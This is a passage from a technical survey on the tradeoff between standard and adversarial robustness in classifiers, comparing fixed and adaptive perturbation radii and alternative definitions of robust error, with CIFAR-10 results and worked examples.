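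The theory gives only an upper limit on the standard loss of a robust-optimal classifier. That loss can't exceed the classifier's robust loss, which is at most the record network's robust loss, or about 26% if AutoAttack found nearly all of that network's errors. The limit falls to 7.3% if we trust the human labels and suppose that the best robust classifier would fail only on the 727 invalid images. Even this lower limit is larger than the 5.8-point gap in standard accuracy between the record network and the best ordinary ones, so the present evidence can't exclude a conflict of that size.

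It is more likely to be smaller, because unclear pictures raise the robust loss without forcing the two optima to differ, and the images that looked like another class made up only 2.8% of the test set. As a rough guess, a conflict at 8/255 might lower standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a few points, or not at all.

The robust errors are easier to judge. The record network failed on 2,629 images, of which 1,902 (about 72%) were still valid by the human test. If people can recognise these images after the attack, a better classifier should be able to. By that standard, the network made these errors because of something it failed to learn.

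## Adapting the radius or the loss, and the case for keeping both fixed

Whether the standard and robust losses conflict depends on the radius r. On benchmarks like CIFAR-10, researchers choose r and apply it to every image. Several groups have proposed varying the radius from input to input, or changing what counts as a robust error, so that a Bayes classifier is optimal again. The objection to all of these proposals is that the amount by which an attacker can perturb an input doesn't depend on the data distribution.

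### One radius for every input

A single radius can be a poor choice even when one classifier minimises both losses. Chowdhury and Urner show this with four equally likely points in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) has label 0 and (−1, 1.1) has label 1. On the right, (1, 0.9) has label 0 and (1, 2) has label 1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 classifies all four correctly, and an adversary with r up to 0.1 can't push any of them across it.

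This boundary passes only 0.1 above the point (1, 0.9), even though the nearest point of the other class is 1.1 away from that point. Raising the boundary to height 1.45 on the right would put it 0.55 away from both right-hand points. At r = 0.1, both boundaries have zero robust loss, so minimizing that loss does not favour the higher one.

A larger radius would favour the second boundary, but once r exceeds 0.2, the adversary can move each point in the left-hand pair onto the other. Every robust-optimal classifier then gives both points the same label and has a standard loss of ¼. To avoid this, we have to keep r small everywhere because of one close pair. Choosing a radius for each class, as *Taming the Long Tail* does, wouldn't help here because both classes occur on both sides.

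### Letting the Bayes classifier set the radius

Chowdhury and Urner want a classifier to be as robust at each input as the data allow. Their adaptive loss uses the margin-canonical Bayes classifier, which gives empty space the label of the nearest region that contains data. The loss assigns each input x the largest ball around x on which this Bayes classifier gives a single label. A classifier makes an adaptive error at x if it mislabels x or if its label changes anywhere in that ball. In the example, the balls have radius 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right.

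With this loss, some Bayes classifier is always optimal. The adaptive loss of any classifier is at least its standard loss, which is at least L₀*. The margin-canonical classifier assigns a single label throughout each of its balls, so its adaptive loss is exactly L₀*. Any other minimiser must therefore have standard loss L₀*, so it is also a Bayes classifier.

However, nobody can compute the adaptive loss from data. Evaluating the standard or robust loss on a test example requires only h, x and y. The adaptive loss also requires the Bayes classifier's decision boundary, which is what the learner is trying to find.

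The exact definition is also very sensitive to small mistakes. In the first threshold example, where inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the Bayes threshold is ½, moving the classifier's threshold from ½ to 0.499 raises the standard loss from 0.1 to 0.1008. But the adaptive loss jumps from 0.1 to 0.55, because the ball around every input on the left reaches ½ and the classifier therefore changes its answer inside each ball.

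*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, independently proposes nearly the same ideal classifier, but with a less brittle requirement. It replaces the ball around each input x with the region of all points closer to x than to any data of the other class. In the threshold example, the region for the input at 0.1 ends at 0.3, halfway to the other class. A threshold at 0.499 violates this requirement only for inputs between 0.498 and 0.5.

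Even when there is a gap between the classes, the regions of two inputs from opposite classes can meet at a single point, and the boundary would have to pass exactly through it. For learning, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore shrink the regions. They choose a factor κ below 1 and keep in the region of each input x only the points whose distance to x is less than κ times their distance to the other class. For two inputs at 0 and 1 and κ = ½, the regions end at ⅓ and ⅔, and any threshold between those values separates them.

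They prove that their ideal classifier is constant on each of the full regions and as accurate as a Bayes classifier. No classifier with that accuracy can be constant on larger regions around every input, but one can be constant on larger regions around some inputs. For example, raising the boundary between the two left-hand points from 1 to 1.05 increases the lower point's robustness radius by 0.05 and reduces the upper point's by the same amount.

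### Learning with adaptive radii

Chowdhury and Urner's substitute for the adaptive loss uses only a training sample. Each training point is the center of a ball whose radius is the distance to the nearest training point with a different label, multiplied by a factor c. The sample loss is the share of training points for which h assigns some point in the ball a label other than the training point's own.

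If c is at most ½, balls with different labels never overlap, because two points with different labels at distance D each have a radius of at most cD, and the two radii add up to at most D. With c = ½, the four-point example gets the same radii as before, 0.1 and 0.55. For training, one can draw random points from each ball, give them the label of its centre and add them to the sample.

Their theorem covers the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest ball. It assumes deterministic labels and inputs in a cube with sides of length 1. Choose a tolerance ε and let r be the largest radius at which the margin rate is at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's standard loss is at most 2ε if the number of examples n satisfies

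n ≥ 3^d · d^(d/2) / (e · δ · ε · r^d)

where d is the number of dimensions and e is about 2.718. (The paper gives the bound as ε, but its proof allows ε for each of two kinds of error.)

The proof cuts the cube into cells of diameter r/3. With this many examples, cells without a training point contain at most ε of the data. Suppose an input x shares a cell with a correctly labelled training point, but the ball of a wrongly labelled point is closer. That ball's radius is at most half the distance between the two training points, because they have opposite labels. By the triangle inequality, the wrongly labelled point is then within r of x. So x lies in the Bayes classifier's margin area, which also contains at most ε of the data. The same argument works for random points drawn from the balls, provided the original training points stay in the sample.

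With ε = δ = 0.05 and r = 0.1, the theorem requires about 265,000 examples in two dimensions and about 10²² in ten. It guarantees that the nearest-neighbour rule still becomes accurate under the standard loss when the sample is expanded, but not that the rule is constant on the balls where the adaptive loss requires it to be. Chowdhury and Urner conjecture that other learners also stay consistent for the standard loss when c is at most ½.

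The assumption of deterministic labels matters because noisy labels make the balls much smaller. In the threshold example, one label in ten differs from the more likely one. With 1,000 training examples, a point at 0.1 with label 0 typically has a neighbour with label 1 about 0.005 away. Its ball therefore has a radius of about 0.0025, although the Bayes boundary is 0.4 away. More data makes the balls even smaller. Even without expansion, the nearest-neighbour rule's standard loss on such data approaches 0.18, although 0.1 is possible.

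In experiments with small neural networks, Chowdhury and Urner used c = ⅔, which is above the limit in their theorem. They compared adaptive balls with balls of several fixed sizes on five artificial datasets and six small real ones. Adaptive balls had the lowest standard loss, or tied for it, on ten of the eleven datasets. On the other, their loss was 0.017 and the lowest was 0.016. The biggest gains came on artificial data whose classes are close in some places and far apart in others. On one such dataset, the standard loss was 0.04 with adaptive balls and 0.095 with the best fixed size. They estimated the adaptive loss by testing ten random points in each ball, a much weaker test than searching for the worst point.

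Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give robustness guarantees that allow noisy labels, for methods that classify by a vote among nearby training examples. The standard risk of a vote among the k nearest of n examples converges to the Bayes risk if k grows without limit but k/n goes to zero. For the robust version, k must also grow faster than log n, because the classifier has to be right at every point of a region. With a million examples, log n is about 14. A vote among 15 neighbours where η = 0.3 is wrong 5% of the time, so some of the thousands of short stretches near such a place will almost certainly have the wrong label. Those stretches add little to the standard loss, but the classifier is not robust at any input whose region contains one.

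Kernel methods, which give closer examples more weight, also converge if the weight falls off fast enough with distance and the scale shrinks slowly enough as data accumulate. Histogram methods, which divide the space into cells and take a vote in each, can fail because cells in empty space receive no votes. In a simulation with 20% label noise, an exponential kernel approached the best possible value of 80% for both accuracy and robustness. A kernel whose weight fell off too slowly reached good accuracy but not good robustness. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri could measure this only because they had built the data themselves, since nobody can compute the regions for real data.

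### Which label an altered input should have

Other proposals leave the radius unchanged and change what counts as an error. Suppose that a true rule assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs that never occur in the data. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three things to compare the classifier's answer with after the adversary moves x to z, as follows.

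| The answer at z should match | Their name for the error | Always optimal |
|---|---|---|
| the classifier's own answer at x | prediction change | any constant classifier |
| the true label of x | corrupted instance | the robust-optimal classifiers |
| the true label of z | error region | the true rule |

The loss in the first row ignores the true labels. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) sets it aside because a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent but may be no better than guessing. The second row is the robust loss used so far.

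Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition, under which the true rule has zero loss at every radius. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues argue for the same definition in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), where inputs are strings of bits. For example, if the true rule outputs 1 when an odd number of certain bits are 1, flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. Under the usual robust loss, this rule has a loss of 1 as soon as the adversary can flip one bit, whereas the error-region definition counts its changed output as correct.

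The usual loss can also be too lenient. Suppose the true label is 1 when two bits are both 1, and a classifier wrongly requires 18 other bits to be 1 as well. It is wrong on about a quarter of random strings. On the other strings, an adversary has to flip about ten bits to change the classifier's answer, so the classifier looks very robust. But by flipping at most two bits, the adversary can almost always make the true label 1 while the classifier still answers 0.

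Computing the loss under this definition requires the true labels of altered inputs, but a dataset contains only the labels of the originals. Gourdeau and colleagues show how serious this problem is with two rules, one that returns the first bit of an input and one that returns the second. If the two bits are always equal in the data, both rules have zero standard loss, and a learner cannot tell from any sample which one is true. Flipping one of the bits makes the rules disagree. For any classifier the learner returns, the error-region losses under the two rules add up to at least 1, so their average is at least ½.

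They extend this argument to every class of rules except those with only one rule, or with two rules that disagree on every input. For any other class, no learner can succeed on all data distributions with a reasonable number of examples, even if the adversary may flip only one bit. Learning can be feasible under assumptions about the distribution. For example, rules that require certain bits to be 1 can feasibly be learned on evenly spread data if the number of bits the adversary may flip grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. A later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), gives a lower bound on the number of examples that doubles with each extra bit the adversary may flip.

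Even when the true rule is optimal, nearly correct rules can fail to be robust. Diochnos and colleagues prove that for random strings of n bits, an adversary can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits, or about 117 bits when n is 10,000.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, replace the true rule with a reference classifier, which for photographs could be human vision. An alteration counts against h only if it leaves the reference's label unchanged and h matched that label before the alteration but not after. If the reference is a Bayes classifier, it has zero loss from such alterations, so minimising the standard loss plus any multiple λ of this adversarial loss always produces a Bayes classifier. This approach requires a reference that can label altered inputs, and the tradeoff returns if that reference isn't a Bayes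 classifier.

They also prove that, with the usual definition of an attack, no Bayes classifier is optimal once λ is large enough, provided that every Bayes classifier has data in its margin area. This result is limited because the ordinary robust loss corresponds to λ = 1, which may not be large enough. In the threshold example at r = 0.05, the threshold at ½ is optimal at λ = 1 but not for λ > 1.

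Their definition doesn't make adversarial training unnecessary either. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have means 2.5 from the origin on opposite sides, with standard deviation 1, and each input also has 10,000 features of pure noise with the same standard deviation. The Bayes classifier ignores the noise features and has a standard loss of 0.6%. One of their constructions gives each noise feature a tiny weight, and with these numbers the standard loss rises only to 1.0%. But an adversary who changes every noise feature by 0.125 can raise that classifier's loss to 99%, without changing the Bayes classifier's answer on any input. Training on standard loss alone would do little to rule out such a classifier.

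### Comparing probabilities instead of labels

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, apply a similar idea to the losses used in training. Let f(z) be the probability of label 1 that a model predicts at z, and let D measure how far apart two predictions are. The usual robust training loss and their self-consistent version are

usual: the average over x of the largest D(η(x), f(z)) for z within r of x

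self-consistent: the average over x of the largest D(η(z), f(z)) for z within r of x

Suppose η rises gradually from 0.6 to 0.9 across some region. The likelier label is 1 throughout, so the labels don't conflict. But the usual loss penalises a model that predicts η correctly, because its prediction at z differs from η(x). Minimising that loss flattens the predictions. The self-consistent loss is zero when f = η, and choosing the likelier label under f at each point then gives a Bayes classifier.

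The price is again that one needs η at points where there are no labels. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate how η changes around each training image, but the estimates were too noisy to use. They instead relate the two losses through the triangle inequality. If D is a proper distance, U the usual loss and S the self-consistent one, then

|U − C| ≤ S ≤ U + C

where C measures how much η itself varies within r. Lowering U helps at first, because it lowers the upper limit on S. Once U falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower limit. In their one-dimensional demonstration, C was about 0.12, and S started to rise at about the point where U reached that value. They suggest that this could explain why robust networks often get worse late in training.

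In practice, they train with the usual loss but measure D by squared error instead of a logarithmic measure. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this change to TRADES raised a small network's standard accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and its robust accuracy from 49.1% to 49.4%. For a larger network trained with a million synthetic images, standard accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.6% and robust accuracy from 63.6% to 63.7%. These gains support squared error as a training loss, but they are weaker evidence for the new definition, because none of the networks minimised it directly.

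Pang and colleagues keep the usual test for labels, as opposed to probabilities. They argue that their criterion is equivalent to this test if the likelier label never changes within r of an input. But then the Bayes classifier's margin area is empty, so the two lowest losses were already equal. When the likelier label does change within r, their criterion becomes an error-region definition and does not count the Bayes classifier's change of answer as an error.

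### Robustness to most perturbations

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) keeps the original label and the fixed radius but does not require the classifier to withstand every perturbation. An input counts as an error only if the classifier mislabels more than a fraction ρ of the points within distance r of it. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier has to be right on at least 99% of those points.

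The Bayes classifier doesn't become exactly optimal under the relaxed requirement, but it can come very close when the inputs have many dimensions. For linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes, Robey and colleagues show that the relaxed requirement moves each mean towards the other by a distance v, which is smaller than the r by which the usual adversary in effect moves it. The distance v is chosen so that a share ρ of the ball lies farther than v from its centre in a given direction. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, v is only about 0.042r for ρ = 0.01. In the earlier example with means at −2 and 2 and a 20% minority, the usual loss at r = 1.5 moves the threshold from 0.347 to 1.39, while the relaxed loss with this v moves it to 0.358.

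The conflict nearly disappears because the harmful perturbations make up a tiny share of the ball, but those are the perturbations an attacker looks for. Robey and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show the resulting loss of adversarial robustness.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Images with 99% of perturbations classified correctly | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
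| Robust to most perturbations | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |

Their method loses almost no standard accuracy and does best against random perturbations. Against an attacker, it is as helpless as ordinary training.

### When an attacker can reach r

Chowdhury and Urner argue that whether a change of label is justified should depend on the process generating the data. But for someone under attack, r depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose a spammer can change ten words of a message, which is enough to make it identical to an ordinary newsletter. Under the error-region definition, a filter that lets the message through is correct, because that text is normally a newsletter, even though the recipient still gets spam. The usual robust loss counts this as an error because it uses the original message's label. Diochnos and colleagues' term "corrupted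 instance" fits this task well, since the filter has to recover the original's label from a corrupted copy.

Redefining robustness cannot restore information that the attacker has destroyed. If the attacker can make two messages with different correct labels identical, any filter has to treat them alike and get one of them wrong. The robust-optimal classifier then gives up standard accuracy on one message to classify the other correctly under attack.

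A radius that shrinks near the boundary hides this choice, because it is smallest for the inputs whose predicted labels an attacker can change most easily. Suppose the attacker in the four-point example can move each point by up to 0.3. The classifier that Chowdhury and Urner prefer has an adaptive loss of zero, but the attacker can push both left-hand points across its boundary, so it misclassifies half the data under attack. A classifier that gives both left-hand points the label 1 misclassifies only a quarter.

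This argument is right about what an attacker can do, but the robust loss is also computed as if every input were attacked. Suppose the attacker alters only a fraction *a* of the inputs in the four-point example, chosen at random. The adaptive classifier then misclassifies *a*/2 of the data, while the one that merges the left-hand points misclassifies ¼ whatever *a* is. If all errors are equally harmful, merging is better only when the attacker alters more than half the inputs. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, merging is better once *a* exceeds 1/11. How much standard accuracy to give up therefore depends on how common and how harmful attacks are, as well as on the radius.

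The usual robust loss also allows inputs from any class to be perturbed, but a real attacker may control only one class. In spam filtering, for example, only spammers disguise their messages. When only one class can be perturbed, a robust loss of zero requires the classes to be r apart instead of 2r. Modelling the attack more precisely can therefore remove some of the conflict between standard and robust accuracy without weakening protection against real attacks.

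On image benchmarks, r probably does not describe an attacker, because someone who can upload any file can change a pixel by far more than 8/255. That limit mostly serves as a proxy for changes that preserve the picture's content, and human studies suggest that it sometimes fails even as a proxy. A definition based on whether the true label has changed is closer to what researchers mean, although it is harder to measure.

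The two views also agree more often than their advocates suggest. In the four-point example, a defender who expects a reach of 0.1 can require robustness at that radius and then use the adaptive loss to choose among the classifiers that achieve it. This selects the boundary that rises on the right, without increasing standard or robust loss. The same is true whenever the lowest robust loss equals the Bayes risk, because the margin-canonical Bayes classifier then also minimizes robust loss. The views conflict only when the attacker's reach is large enough to create errors that even the best classifier can't avoid.

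Some systems can also abstain. *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* (Merkli et al., 2022) trains models to be robust only where they are accurate, and lets a model abstain where it isn't robust. Combining such models raised the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 26.2% to 87.8%, and its standard accuracy from 97.8% to 98.0%. The radius was 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, which makes the problem much easier than the leaderboard's.

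A fixed radius suits spam, fraud and malware, where someone profits from disguising an input and the disguise doesn't change what it is. It also suits stickers on a road sign, because a stop sign still means stop no matter what the altered image looks like. Camera sensor noise isn't aimed at the classifier, so robustness to most perturbations is enough, and adversarial training would give up accuracy for unnecessary protection. Adaptive radii suit tasks without a known attacker, where the aim is to keep the classifier from changing its answer senselessly and the classes are much closer together in some places than in others.

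Credit scoring can require both kinds of loss. If an applicant pays off a debt, both the input and the lending risk change, so the score should reflect the new input, as the error-region definition requires. If the applicant hides the debt, the input changes but the risk doesn't, so the lender needs the original input's label.
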